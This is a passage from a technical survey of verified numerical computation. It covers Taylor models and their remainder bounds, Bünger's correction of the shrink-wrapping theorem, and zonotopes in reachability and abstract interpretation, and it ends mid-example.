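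The weakness also affects products of independent quantities. If x and y are independent and both lie in [1, 3], the affine product is 4 + 2ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃, again with the range [−1, 9], while the interval rule gives the exact range, [1, 9]. For positive independent quantities with radii u and v, the affine lower bound is always too low by 2uv. Affine arithmetic can improve on an interval product only when the factors depend on each other, because the interval rule is already exact for independent factors.

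Carrying an ordinary interval alongside each affine form solves this problem. De Figueiredo and Stolfi proposed this in 1997, and INTLAB uses it throughout. After each operation, INTLAB intersects the range of the affine form with the result of interval arithmetic, so the bounds are never wider than those from intervals alone. The intersection also shortens the interval over which the next function must be approximated linearly. In the example, INTLAB approximates the reciprocal on [1, 9] instead of [−1, 9] and returns [0.11, 1].

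The combination does not reduce the running time. INTLAB took 0.32 seconds to iterate the Hénon map fifty times with affine forms and 0.05 seconds with intervals. For searches such as the one on Branin's function, INTLAB's demonstration therefore suggests trying intervals first and using affine arithmetic only on the boxes still undecided.

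## Taylor models

A Taylor model represents a quantity as a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval guaranteed to contain the error. Affine arithmetic keeps only linear terms, so every multiplication turns its quadratic part into an independent error. A Taylor model keeps quadratic and higher terms up to a chosen degree and puts only the terms beyond that degree into the interval.

### Polynomial and remainder

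Let f be a function of m variables on a box D with centre c. A Taylor model of order n for f consists of a polynomial P of degree at most n and an interval I, the remainder interval, such that

f(x) − P(x − c) lies in I for every x in D.

P is usually the Taylor polynomial of f at c, but the definition does not require this. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) defines a Taylor model as the set of all continuous functions whose difference from the polynomial stays within the interval, so one function has many models. For example, on [−1, 1], both 1 + x + [−0.125, 0.125] and the tighter 1 + x + [0, 0.125] are order-one models of 1 + x + x²/8.

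Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, give order-two models of two standard functions on [−ln 2, ln 2], which is about [−0.693, 0.693]:

eˣ: 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]

cos x: 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010]

The first remainder comes from Taylor's theorem, which gives the polynomial's error as x³e^ξ/6 for some ξ between 0 and x. On this interval |x³| is at most 0.334 and e^ξ is at most 2, so the error cannot exceed 0.112.

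### Addition, multiplication and composition

To add two Taylor models, one adds the polynomials and the remainders separately:

(P + I) + (Q + J) = (P + Q) + (I + J).

Equal powers with opposite signs cancel exactly, as equal noise symbols do in affine forms.

Multiplying out the product gives PQ + PJ + QI + IJ. The polynomial PQ can have degree 2n, so the program keeps its terms up to degree n and bounds the rest by interval arithmetic. If B(·) denotes an interval that contains a polynomial's range on D, the new remainder is

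B(terms of PQ above degree n) + B(P)J + B(Q)I + IJ.

For eˣ cos x, the product of the two polynomials is 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4, because the quadratic terms cancel. An order-two model keeps 1 + x. The cubic term lies in [−0.167, 0.167] and the quartic term in [−0.058, 0]. The three products that involve remainders lie in [0, 0.020], [−0.112, 0.112] and [−0.002, 0.002]. Adding everything up gives

eˣ cos x in 1 + x + [−0.339, 0.301].

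The true difference between eˣ cos x and 1 + x ranges over about [−0.155, 0.078]. Neher and colleagues print the remainder as [−0.295, 0.485], but misplace a decimal point in two of the products.

To apply a function such as exp to a Taylor model, a program first splits off the constant term a and calls the rest w, so that exp(a + w) = eᵃ exp(w). It then inserts w into the series 1 + w + w²/2 + …, applies the product rule, and adds a bound on the series error over the whole range of w. For exp(cos x), the constant term is 1 and w = −x²/2 + [0, 0.010], which lies in [−0.241, 0.010]. Since w² begins with x⁴, an order-two model puts all of exp(w) − 1 − w into the remainder, where it contributes [0, 0.030]. Multiplying by e gives

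exp(cos x) in 2.718 − 1.359x² + [0, 0.110].

If the condition on the range of w is violated, the resulting model may not enclose the true value. Neher and colleagues show this by substituting the model of cos x into the model of eˣ above, which gives 2.5 − x² + [−0.161, 0.162]. At x = 0 this allows at most 2.662, but the true value is e, about 2.718. The enclosure fails here because the remainder of the outer model holds only for arguments up to 0.693, and cos x takes values up to 1.

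Rounding errors are simpler to handle than in affine arithmetic. The program stores each coefficient as an ordinary floating-point number and widens the remainder by a bound on all the rounding errors.

### The example x(10 − x)

For x in [4, 6], write x = 5 + t with t in [−1, 1]. Then

x(10 − x) = (5 + t)(5 − t) = 25 − t².

An order-two Taylor model represents this product exactly, with remainder 0, but the program must still bound the polynomial to obtain a range. If it treats the square as a single operation, t² lies in [0, 1] and the program gets the true range, [24, 25]. If it multiplies t by t as though the factors were independent, it bounds t² by [−1, 1] and gets [24, 26], the same range as the simple product rule of affine arithmetic gives.

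On [3, 5], the substitution x = 4 + t gives 24 + 2t − t², again with no remainder. Even with the exact bound on t², adding the ranges of the terms gives [21, 26], while the true range is [21, 25]. The overestimate comes from the dependency problem within the polynomial, since t occurs twice.

### How fast the remainder shrinks

Berz and Makino (1998), in *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods*, state that the accuracy of an order-n model scales with the (n + 1)-th power of the domain. For a function of one variable on [c − r, c + r], Taylor's theorem bounds the error of the polynomial by

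M rⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!,

where M is the largest absolute value of the (n + 1)-th derivative on the interval. At order five, halving the interval divides rⁿ⁺¹ by 64. For eˣ the bound is 0.0038 on [−1, 1], 0.000036 on [−0.5, 0.5] and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ on [−0.1, 0.1].

The claim requires f to have n + 1 bounded derivatives on the whole domain. ReLU fails this condition on any interval around zero. Since ReLU(rx) = r ReLU(x) for positive r, the error of the best polynomial approximation of any fixed degree on [−r, r] is proportional to r, and raising the degree changes only the constant.

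The power law describes behavior as the domain narrows, so even for a smooth function it doesn't guarantee a tight enclosure at a given width. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) gives the example 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1]. The function's true range is about [0.476, 1.003], and plain interval arithmetic gives [0.476, 1.111]. The Taylor series at 0 doesn't converge at the endpoints. Its terms of degree two, four and six have sizes 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94 there, so raising the order doesn't reduce the remainder.

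The error bound of a convergent series can also grow with the order before it shrinks. In *Polynomial Inclusion Functions*, de Weerdt, van Kampen and colleagues expand cos(πx) on [0, 3] around 1.5 and find that the bounds of every order from zero to four go outside [−1, 1] somewhere. The formula above explains why, since it gives an error bound of 4.7 at order zero that rises to 20.5 at order three and falls below 1 only at order ten.

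Rounding also limits how small the remainder can get. Neumaier adds a term of the size of the machine precision to the power law, and this term does not shrink with the domain.

### The number of coefficients

A polynomial of degree n in m variables has up to

(n + m)! / (n! m!)

coefficients. For n = 5 and m = 10 that makes 3,003, where a linear expression in the same ten variables has 11. Multiplying two such polynomials and keeping the terms up to degree five takes 53,130 products of coefficients. The last column of the table shows the count for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

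| Order | 2 variables | 10 variables | 784 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 785 |
| 2 | 6 | 66 | 308,505 |
| 5 | 21 | 3,003 | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 66 | 184,756 | 2.6 × 10²² |

Many of a Taylor model's coefficients may be zero in practice, and a program that stores only the nonzero ones needs less memory. Even so, Taylor models suit problems with few variables, such as the six numbers that describe the position and velocity of a body in space.

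### Accelerator physics and earlier work

Berz and his group came to Taylor models from the design of particle accelerators. A storage ring keeps a beam circulating for very many turns, and its designers need to know whether small deviations from the ideal orbit remain small. A polynomial can describe how one turn changes a particle's deviation, but a proof of stability also needs a bound on the polynomial's error. *Computation and Application of Taylor Polynomials with Interval Remainder Bounds* (Berz and Hoffstätter, 1998) cites several earlier studies of long-term stability in such machines. Makino's 1998 thesis on nonlinear motion in accelerators gives explicit formulas for Taylor model operations, and the group's software, COSY INFINITY, was originally a beam physics program.

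The construction is older. Neumaier dates it to about 1980 and, like de Weerdt and colleagues, credits Oscar Lanford, who used Taylor arithmetic with complex numbers in the first proof of the Feigenbaum conjecture, a statement about how certain systems become chaotic through repeated period doubling. In 1984, Jean-Pierre Eckmann, Hans Koch and Peter Wittwer published the full details for functions of two complex variables, including rounding, composition and Fortran code. Edgar Kaucher described an implementation for any number of real variables in 1987.

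These versions differ in how they store errors. Eckmann and his co-authors made every coefficient a narrow interval and bounded the rest by a norm, while COSY INFINITY uses floating-point coefficients and a single remainder interval. Neumaier had seen no convincing evidence that COSY INFINITY's arrangement is an essential improvement. He regards the work of Berz's group as independent of Lanford's and credits it with making the method popular. The group's main additions were efficient software, free for academic use, and applications that had not been handled with earlier interval methods.

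Moore had already used Taylor polynomials with error intervals in 1962, but he bounded the error in a separate calculation. A Taylor model computes the error bound alongside the polynomial. Neumaier estimates that for narrow intervals the combined calculation is probably tighter by a factor of n + 1.

### Affine arithmetic as a special case

An order-one Taylor model looks like an affine form with an interval attached, but affine arithmetic is not a special case of Taylor models. Subtracting a computed quantity from itself gives zero in affine arithmetic, because the approximation errors are stored as noise symbols that cancel. In a Taylor model, the polynomial parts cancel but the remainder interval doubles in width.

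Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let y = x². The linear part of x² at 0 vanishes, so the order-one Taylor model of y is the interval [0, 1] and nothing else. Subtracting it from itself gives

y − y in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

In affine arithmetic, ŷ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, and ŷ − ŷ is exactly 0 because the shared symbol ε₂ cancels. The Taylor model loses this cancellation because its remainder is an interval with no symbol identifying the error, so subtraction treats two copies of the same error as unrelated.

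Raising the order only shifts the problem to terms of higher degree. At order two, y is exactly x² and y − y = 0, but x³ has the remainder [−1, 1], so computing x³ − x³ gives [−2, 2].

An affine form is a Taylor model of order one with remainder 0 only if the polynomial can gain new variables during the computation. Whenever an operation produces a remainder interval, one replaces it with its midpoint plus its half-width times a new variable between −1 and 1, as affine arithmetic does with each approximation error. Neumaier likewise classes affine arithmetic among first-order Taylor forms but notes that it expands functions in intermediate errors as well as in the inputs. Without this replacement, order-one Taylor models behave like Messine's AF1 forms, which collect all errors in one term and also give [−1, 1] for y − y.

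The linear part must also be allowed to differ from the Taylor polynomial. For 1/x on [1, 2], the tangent at 1.5 leaves a remainder of [0, 0.111], with half-width 0.056, while the Chebyshev line reduces the half-width to 0.043. Bünger's definition allows either line, although the usual arithmetic uses the tangent.

At order one, each new variable adds a single coefficient, so an affine form with 10 inputs and 100 named errors has 111 coefficients. At order five, a polynomial in the same variables would need up to 153 million. Taylor models keep high-order polynomials manageable by using a single anonymous remainder instead of a variable for each error.

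### Bounding the polynomial

A Taylor model replaces the problem of bounding f with that of bounding a polynomial. Neumaier objects that bounding the polynomial is itself hard, and that the quality of the final range depends on the method used.

He measures a method's quality by its approximation order. A method has order s if, on every box of width w, its result exceeds the true range by at most a constant times wˢ. Evaluating the polynomial term by term has order two, however high its degree. In the expression 24 + 2t − t², narrowing t from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1] reduces the excess from 1 to 0.01, and a model of order ten would do no better. The (n + 1)-th power therefore applies to the enclosure of the function at each point, not to the enclosure of its range.

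Makino's thesis contains a remedy, the linear dominated range bounder. If a variable has coefficient a in the linear part, and the higher-order terms and remainder together have width d, then the maximum must lie within d/|a| of the end of that variable's interval where the linear part is largest. The bounder discards the rest of the interval, recentres the polynomial on what remains, and repeats. For 24 + 2t − t², a is 2 and d is 1, so the maximum lies in [0.5, 1]. The upper bound falls from 26 to 25.06 after one step and to 25.004 after two. The true maximum is 25.

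The method can also stall at the first step. Neumaier's example is −x₁² − … − xₙ² with every variable in [0.1h, 1.1h]. At the centre, each linear coefficient a has size 1.2h. If the program bounds each quadratic term by [−h²/4, h²/4], three variables give a total width d = 1.5h². Then d/|a| is 1.25h, which exceeds the box's side length h, so the program discards nothing. Bounding the squares exactly prevents the stall with three or four variables, but not with five.

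Makino also proposed computing the exact range of all terms up to degree two and treating only the higher terms with intervals. This achieves order three but requires considering 3ⁿ cases for n variables, or 59,049 for ten, because each variable may be at its lower end, at its upper end or in between when the quadratic reaches its extreme. Vladik Kreinovich showed that bounding ranges to the accuracy that order three implies is NP-hard. This suggests that no simple method will avoid such growth, since every known algorithm for NP-hard problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

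The difference between orders two and three matters in global optimisation, where a program discards boxes that cannot contain the minimum. Neumaier cites Baker Kearfott and Kaisheng Du, who found that any method below order three leaves a cluster of small boxes around each minimum, and that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Hoefkens (2001), in *Rigorous Numerical Analysis with High-Order Taylor Models*, writes that Taylor models alleviate the "dimensionality curse". Neumaier answers that in early optimisation tests Taylor models delayed the exponential growth very little.

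His own examples show when the extra terms are worth having. The expression

1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²)

is always 0. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.202, 0.222]. A centred form, which adds the value at the midpoint to an interval slope times the distance from it, gives [−0.040, 0.040]. With order-five Taylor models the polynomials cancel, and only remainders of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ are left.

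Taylor models offer little benefit when there is little cancellation. For 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) on the same interval, the radius is 0.126 with interval arithmetic, 0.087 with the centred form and 0.080 with Taylor models. For (1 + x)⁴, interval arithmetic is exact with a radius of 0.404, but expanding the power and evaluating it in nested form raises the radius to 0.464. Neumaier concludes that the extra computation Taylor models require is justified only where there is substantial cancellation.

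### Wrapping in the remainder

The most important application of Taylor models is solving differential equations with uncertain starting values. After each time step, the solver describes the set of possible states by a polynomial in the starting values plus a box of remainders, and this set becomes the input to the next step. The polynomial can describe a curved set, whereas a box or parallelogram that encloses such a set also includes points outside it.

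In 1998, Berz and Makino reported solutions of orders up to twelve, with up to thirteen digits of accuracy, and a substantial reduction of the wrapping effect. According to Neumaier, Berz elsewhere claimed the "practical elimination" of the wrapping effect. Neumaier calls this claim unfounded and supports his objection with the repeated linear step x → Ax + b.

On such a step the polynomial part is exact up to rounding. The remainder box has no coefficients, so it cannot rotate with the polynomial, and each step multiplies its widths by |A|, as in ordinary interval arithmetic. In the 45-degree rotation the widths grow by a factor of √2 per step, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches about 1 within 106 steps, or about thirteen revolutions. The cause is the same as in the y − y example. Affine arithmetic would give the rounding error its own noise symbol, and its contributions to the two coordinates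 would rotate together.

Instability makes the growth faster. Neumaier takes a system near an unstable equilibrium, for which

A = (6.2, −3.8; 6.3, −3.7),

with the rows separated by a semicolon. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so true deviations at most about double at each step. The matrix |A| has spectral radius 10. Starting values uncertain by about 10⁻¹⁵ would stay within 0.002 of the equilibrium for 35 steps, but a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the remainder already reaches 1 after about 16.

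The dispute was partly about documentation. Corliss (2002) sorted Neumaier's points into a list of questions for Berz for a workshop at the Fields Institute, including how the software handles rounding errors. Neumaier added to his review that lectures there and at another workshop had since disclosed much of the missing information. Neher and colleagues also attribute some of the debate to cursory descriptions of technical details. They judge Taylor models better for nonlinear equations, especially with large sets of starting values or long time spans, but expect interval methods to perform equally well on linear equations.

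### Shrink wrapping and preconditioning

Berz and Makino use shrink wrapping to address wrapping in the remainder. After a time step, the program enlarges the polynomial's range slightly until it also covers the remainder box, then sets the remainder to zero. The resulting set is larger, but all of it now depends on the polynomial's variables.

Bünger explains the benefit of shrink wrapping with a one-variable example. A quantity has the model x + [−δ, δ] on [−1, 1], and squaring it by the product rule gives the range [−δ(2 + δ), (1 + δ)²]. Shrink wrapping before squaring replaces the model with (1 + δ)x, which has the same range and no remainder, and its square has the range [0, (1 + δ)²]. For δ = 0.1, the range of the square shrinks from [−0.21, 1.21] to [0, 1.21].

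Neumaier expects shrink wrapping to fail on systems that stretch the set in one direction and compress it in another. To absorb the remainder, the program multiplies it by the inverse of the matrix of linear coefficients. As the set becomes long and thin, this matrix becomes nearly singular, and its inverse magnifies the error. Shrink wrapping also breaks the link to the starting values, since a value of the variables no longer identifies one trajectory. Neumaier points out that this makes the result unusable for a standard way of solving boundary-value problems, whereas Lohner's method keeps the link.

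Preconditioning avoids inverting a nearly singular matrix. The program writes the set as a change of coordinates applied to a second Taylor model and keeps the remainder box in the new coordinates. In the QR variant, the new axes are perpendicular and rotate with the set, which extends the idea of Lohner's method to curved sets.

### The flaw in the shrink-wrapping theorem

In a 2003 report, *Suppression of the wrapping effect by Taylor model-based validated integrators*, Makino and Berz stated a theorem that says how much to enlarge the polynomial. They first normalise the model so that its polynomial part is M(x) = x + S(x) on the cube B = [−1, 1]ᵛ, where v is the number of variables and S is small. Let s bound the components of S, let t bound their partial derivatives, and let the remainder lie in [−d, d] in every coordinate. According to the theorem, if s < 1 and vt < 1, multiplying M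 by

q = 1 + d / ((1 − (v − 1)t)(1 − s))

gives a set that contains the range of M together with the remainder.

Bünger found that this is false. The proof starts from the fact that the range of M contains a small box around the origin, and that multiplying by q moves the box's edges outward. The next step is that the boundary of the whole range therefore moves outward by at least as much along every axis, which holds for a box centred on the origin but not for other shapes.

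His first counterexample in two variables is

M(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99), with d = 0.0052.

The bounds s = 0.99 and t = 0.48 give q = 2. The point M(1, 1) = (1, 0.25) belongs to the original range, so the doubled range should contain it. But 2M(x₁, x₂) equals (1, 0.25) only if x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.055, which is outside the cube. The doubled range therefore misses part of the original range.

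S is not small in this example, but Bünger's second counterexample shows that the normalisation does not exclude such cases. He takes M(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + α(x₁² − x₂²)), where S has no constant or linear terms, and proves that the theorem fails for every α between 0 and 1/4 and every d up to 0.05. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.005, the point (0.995, 1.005) lies in the range with its remainder, but reaching it after the enlargement would require x₂ of about 1.0005. Even an error this tiny is unacceptable in a method meant to give guaranteed bounds.

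The corrected version enlarges the cube before applying M, so the new set is M(qB) instead of qM(B). In its simplest form, for v variables, the factor is

q = 1 + d/(1 − vt),

where t now bounds the partial derivatives of S on the enlarged cube qB and vt is below 1. To prove that M(qB) contains M(a) + e, for any a in B and any e in the remainder box, Bünger considers the map h(x) = M(a) + e − S(x) on the cube of half-width q − 1 around a. Its values differ from a by at most vt(q − 1) + d, which equals q − 1, so h maps this small cube into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is a point x with h(x) = x, and for this point M(x) = M(a) + e. In the second counterexample the corrected factor is about 1.0084, compared with 1.0069 from the faulty formula.

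### Comparisons with other solvers

Makino and Berz's 2003 report discusses a test on the Lotka–Volterra equations, a model of predators and prey whose solutions run in cycles. The two starting values lie in [0.95, 1.05] and [2.95, 3.05], and the task is to enclose the solution after one cycle. Lohner's program, AWA, cannot complete it. Bünger reports runs by Ingo Eble in which COSY-VI, the solver of Berz's group, finished in 7 seconds with preconditioning and 23 seconds without it. With either setting, the enclosures had widths of 0.42 and 0.11 for the two variables. Bünger's solver, verifyode, which uses the corrected shrink wrapping, obtained 0.47 and 0.13.

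The best-known application is the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11. Neumaier cites a comparison in which Makino tuned the inputs of both COSY-VI and AWA. COSY-VI's overestimation per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, but COSY-VI took about 60 times as much computing time. AWA completed about three revolutions.

Bünger gives results for a simplified version of the problem that includes only the sun's attraction and assumes the starting positions are known to within 5 × 10⁻⁸. RIOT is Eble's own Taylor model solver. The widths in the table are for the first position coordinate.

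| Solver | Width, 2.75 years | Seconds | Width, 5.5 years | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | 0.000046 | 3 | 0.00089 | 5 |
| COSY-VI, shrink wrapping only | 0.00019 | 2,454 | failed | – |
| COSY-VI with preconditioning | 0.000049 | 1,703 | 0.00015 | 3,427 |
| RIOT | 0.000041 | 34,336 | 0.0086 | 111,640 |
| verifyode | 0.000043 | 3,401 | 0.00012 | 7,467 |

Over the shorter period, AWA is about as accurate as the best Taylor model solvers and hundreds of times faster. But AWA breaks down after 7.44 years and verifyode, which has no preconditioning, after 7.64, whereas COSY-VI with preconditioning reaches 23 years without difficulty. The run times for verifyode come from a newer computer and are only roughly comparable with the others.

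COSY-VI and RIOT both rely on the faulty theorem. Bünger warns that RIOT's results may therefore not be verified, and the same doubt applies to COSY-VI. For the 5.5-year orbit, however, COSY-VI's interval with preconditioning contains verifyode's in all six coordinates, so COSY-VI's enclosure is correct if verifyode's is.

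## Zonotopes in control and program analysis

The set of all values that several affine forms can take jointly is a zonotope. From the late 1990s, researchers in control theory used zonotopes to track the possible states of a system, and researchers in program analysis used them to bound the variables of a program.

### Centre and generators

A zonotope in d dimensions has a centre c and generators g₁, …, gₖ, which are all vectors with d entries. It consists of the points

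c + s₁g₁ + … + sₖgₖ, with every sᵢ between −1 and 1.

The coefficients s₁, …, sₖ range over a k-dimensional cube, so the zonotope is the image of that cube under an affine map.

Each noise symbol's coefficients in a set of affine forms make up one generator of their zonotope. The earlier pair x̂ = 10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄ and ŷ = 20 − 3ε₁ + ε₃ + 4ε₄ gives the centre (10, 20) and the generators (2, −3), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 4). They span an octagon of area 64, half the area of the rectangle [6, 14] × [12, 28]. Conversely, each coordinate of a zonotope is an affine form. In 1993 Comba and Stolfi described such a set as a centre-symmetric polytope that is a projection of a cube, but did not call it a zonotope.

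*Zonotopes as Bounding Volumes* (Guibas, Nguyen and Zhang, 2003) explains that zonotopes are named for the bands, or zones, that faces sharing a generator form around the solid in three dimensions. The paper proposes zonotopes for detecting collisions between objects in computer models, partly because a list of generators is compact. A list of 100 generators can describe a three-dimensional zonotope with 9,900 faces.

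Computing with the list is also easy. A linear map T acts on the centre and on each generator separately. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, has the sum of the two centres as its centre and both lists of generators. The range of a linear combination t · x over the zonotope is

t · c ± (|t · g₁| + … + |t · gₖ|),

which is the range formula for affine forms.

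### A set or a list of forms

A list of forms contains more information than the set, although both determine the same joint range. After eight turns of 45 degrees, the rotating square from the earlier examples has the coordinates ε₁ and ε₂ again, so subtracting the original first coordinate from the final one gives exactly 0. A program that stores only the two sets has two identical squares and can bound the difference only by [−2, 2]. After two turns the set is also unchanged, but the difference is −ε₂ − ε₁, which reaches both −2 and 2.

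A smaller set can therefore lead to worse bounds later. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) shows this with a function f that returns x + 1 if x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise, for x in [−1, 1]. A program that calls f and subtracts x from the result always returns 1 or −1.

One enclosure writes x = ε₁ and y = ε₁ + η₁ for the input and output of f, where η₁ is a new symbol for the uncertainty about the branch. Its zonotope has area 4. The smallest possible zonotope, with corners (0, 1), (1, 2), (0, −1) and (−1, −2), has area 2. Describing it takes two new symbols:

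x = −0.5η₂ − 0.5η₃ and y = −1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃.

The calling program still stores its input as ε₁. With the larger zonotope, subtracting this input gives (ε₁ + η₁) − ε₁ = η₁, which lies in [−1, 1]. With the smaller one, it gives −1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃ − ε₁, which lies in [−3, 3], because no relation is recorded between ε₁ and the new symbols η₂ and η₃.

Symbols with a fixed meaning also help to find test cases. Another of Goubault and Putot's examples approximates the square root of x on [1, 2] by z = 3/8 + 3x/4 − x²/8 and asks how far z² can be from x. After correction of a slip in the constant term of their form for z, affine arithmetic gives

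z² − x = −0.035 − 0.049ε₁ − 0.038ε₂ + 0.024ε₃,

where x = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁. The range is about [−0.145, 0.075], and the true range is [−0.109, 0]. The negative coefficient of ε₁ suggests that the error is largest at ε₁ = 1, where x = 2, and this is indeed the worst case.

### Kühn's enclosures of dynamical systems

In *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, Kühn (1998) studied systems that repeatedly apply a map to a set of starting points. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet used zonotopes in numerical analysis.

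At each step, his method replaces the map near the centre of the current zonotope with a linear map T. It multiplies every generator by T and then adds a small box E that covers the errors from curvature and rounding. In affine arithmetic terms, each side of the box adds a new noise symbol. The errors can therefore rotate with the set, unlike the remainder box of a plain Taylor model.

But every step adds d generators, so after n steps a zonotope that started as a box has (n + 1)d of them. Total computing time therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. Kühn considered this acceptable only for short computations.

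### Order reduction

The order of a zonotope is the number of its generators divided by its dimension. Order reduction replaces a zonotope with one of lower order that contains it. The simplest method chooses some generators and encloses the zonotope they generate in an axis-aligned box. The box's half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the chosen generators' entries for that axis.

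For example, take a zonotope in the plane with centre 0 and the generators

(3, 1), (1, 2), (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, −0.1) and (0, 0.2).

The zonotope has five generators in two dimensions, so its order is 2.5. The absolute values of the last three generators' entries sum to 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second. Replacing these three generators with (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4) reduces the order to 2. Boxing all five generators gives (4.3, 0) and (0, 3.4), which reduces the order to 1.

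| | Order | Range of x | Range of y | Range of x − y | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | ±4.3 | ±3.4 | ±3.5 | 27.96 |
| Three smallest boxed | 2 | ±4.3 | ±3.4 | ±3.7 | 30.48 |
| All boxed | 1 | ±4.3 | ±3.4 | ±7.7 | 58.48 |

The ranges of x and y stay the same, but the box no longer records how its contributions to x and y are related. The enclosure grows only slightly when the boxed generators are short or nearly parallel to an axis. The operation is the same as condensing affine forms, with one new symbol for each coordinate.

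Boxing brings back the wrapping effect, so it matters when a program boxes its generators. Suppose a program keeps two groups of d generators and, at every step, boxes the smaller group together with the new error. Kühn points out that the groups then alternate, so each is boxed about every second step. The overestimation still grows exponentially.

His "cascade reduction" delays boxing the larger group. New errors enter the first group, and the program boxes only that group until it would become larger than the second. It then boxes everything into the second group and empties the first. If T is the identity and each step adds an error of size 1, the sizes of the two groups develop as follows:

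(0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 3), (0, 7).

The program encloses the large group in a box at steps 3, 7 and 15, so the intervals between these reductions keep doubling. Kühn proves that, with m groups, the overestimation after n steps grows no faster than the exponential of a constant times n^(1/m), provided that the errors and the combined effect of the linear maps stay bounded. The computing time per step is proportional to m, which he typically sets between 3 and 15.

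Kühn also gives an example in which Lohner's method fails. Its six steps are a shear, its inverse, a stretch, a second shear, its inverse and the inverse of the stretch. Together they return every point to where it started, but Lohner's rectangles double in size each time. After 1,000 steps the rectangles are too large by a factor of about 10⁵⁰. Kühn's zonotopes with m = 10 show no visible overestimation in the same test, in which each step adds an error of 10⁻¹⁰.

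For a Hénon map with a starting uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁴, the cascade reduction with m = 15 completes more than 33,000 iterations. It uses at most 30 generators between steps, whereas INTLAB's affine forms accumulated 2,502 noise symbols in the Hénon run described earlier. The two maps have different parameters, so these figures can be used to compare storage but not accuracy.

### Reachability of uncertain linear systems

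Reachability analysis encloses all states a system can reach from a set of starting states under bounded disturbances. If the enclosure contains no dangerous state, the system is safe. In 2005 Antoine Girard used zonotopes to compute such enclosures for linear systems with uncertain inputs, and reported good performance in high dimensions.

For a linear system observed at fixed time steps, the reachable set Rₖ₊₁ follows from the previous one by

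Rₖ₊₁ = ΦRₖ ⊕ V,

where the matrix Φ describes one step without disturbance, V encloses the effect of the disturbance, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum. If Rₖ and V are zonotopes, so is Rₖ₊₁, and this step adds no overestimation. In continuous time, V must also cover whatever the disturbance does between two observations.

The number of generators grows here too. With ten state variables and ten generators in V, a box of starting states leads to 10,010 generators after 1,000 steps. Capping the order at 20 leaves 200. In *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, Althoff and Frehse regard zonotopes as one of the two most scalable representations of reachable sets. In *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff note that the computation that zonotope algorithms need depends strongly on the order, so it matters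 how tightly a reduced zonotope encloses the original.

If a safety question depends only on the reachable set, the analysis can discard the record of which generator came from which disturbance. Goubault and Putot needed that record because they wanted to relate a program's variables to its inputs.

### From affine forms to abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, derives properties that hold in every run of a program. For numerical variables, it computes an enclosure of their possible values at each point of the program. Goubault and Putot, of the French research organisation CEA, built such an analysis on affine forms. An early version, extended to cover floating-point errors, runs in Fluctuat, an analyser for industrial programs. Fluctuat's reported applications include safety-critical avionics software.

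Affine arithmetic evaluates formulas, but a program also has branches and loops. A small example in Goubault and Putot (2015), *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Numerical Programs and Systems*, is a loop that starts with an integer x in [−100, 50] and adds 1 as long as x is at most 99. If X is the set of values at the test, it must satisfy

X = [−100, 50] ∪ ((X ∩ (−∞, 99]) + 1).

X starts at [−100, 50], and each pass raises its upper end by 1 until X reaches [−100, 100], where it stops changing. Only values of at least 100 leave the loop, so x ends at 100.

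This calculation uses three operations that affine arithmetic does not define: a union, or join, to combine values from different paths; an intersection to apply the test; and an ordering to recognise when another pass adds nothing.

### An ordering that respects the inputs

One interval is below another if the other contains it. For affine forms, containment is not enough, because a smaller zonotope can lead to a wider final range, as it did for the function f. Goubault and Putot therefore require that, if X is below Y, every later computation starting from X gives a result contained in that of the same computation starting from Y.

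They keep two kinds of symbols. Symbols written ε stand for inputs and approximation errors and have a fixed meaning. Symbols written η cover differences between execution paths. For one variable, let X have the constant and ε coefficients a₀, a₁, …, and let p be the sum of the absolute values of its η coefficients. Let b₀, b₁, … and q be the same for Y. Then X is below Y if

|a₀ − b₀| + |a₁ − b₁| + … ≤ q − p.

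The η terms must grow by at least the total change in the fixed part. For example, ε₁ is below η₁, since 1 ≤ 1 − 0. An enclosure may discard the source of an uncertainty, but this makes it larger in the ordering. The forms ε₁ and −ε₁ have the same range, but neither is below the other, because their coefficients differ by 2 and neither has an η term. With several variables, the inequality must hold for every linear combination of them.

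Checking this condition directly can require solving a number of linear programs that grows exponentially with the number of symbols. Goubault and Putot avoid the full check in loops, where each new enclosure is above the previous one by construction. They prove that in this case ordinary containment of the zonotopes is enough to show that the loop has stabilised.

### Why the join is difficult

Any two intervals have a smallest interval that contains both. The union of two zonotopes is rarely a zonotope, and under Goubault and Putot's ordering, two zonotopes may have several minimal enclosures but no smallest one.

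In one of their examples, the first branch ends with

x = 1 + 2ε₁ and y = −1 + ε₁ − 2ε₂,

and the second with

x = 3 + ε₁ and y = 1 + 2ε₁ − ε₂.

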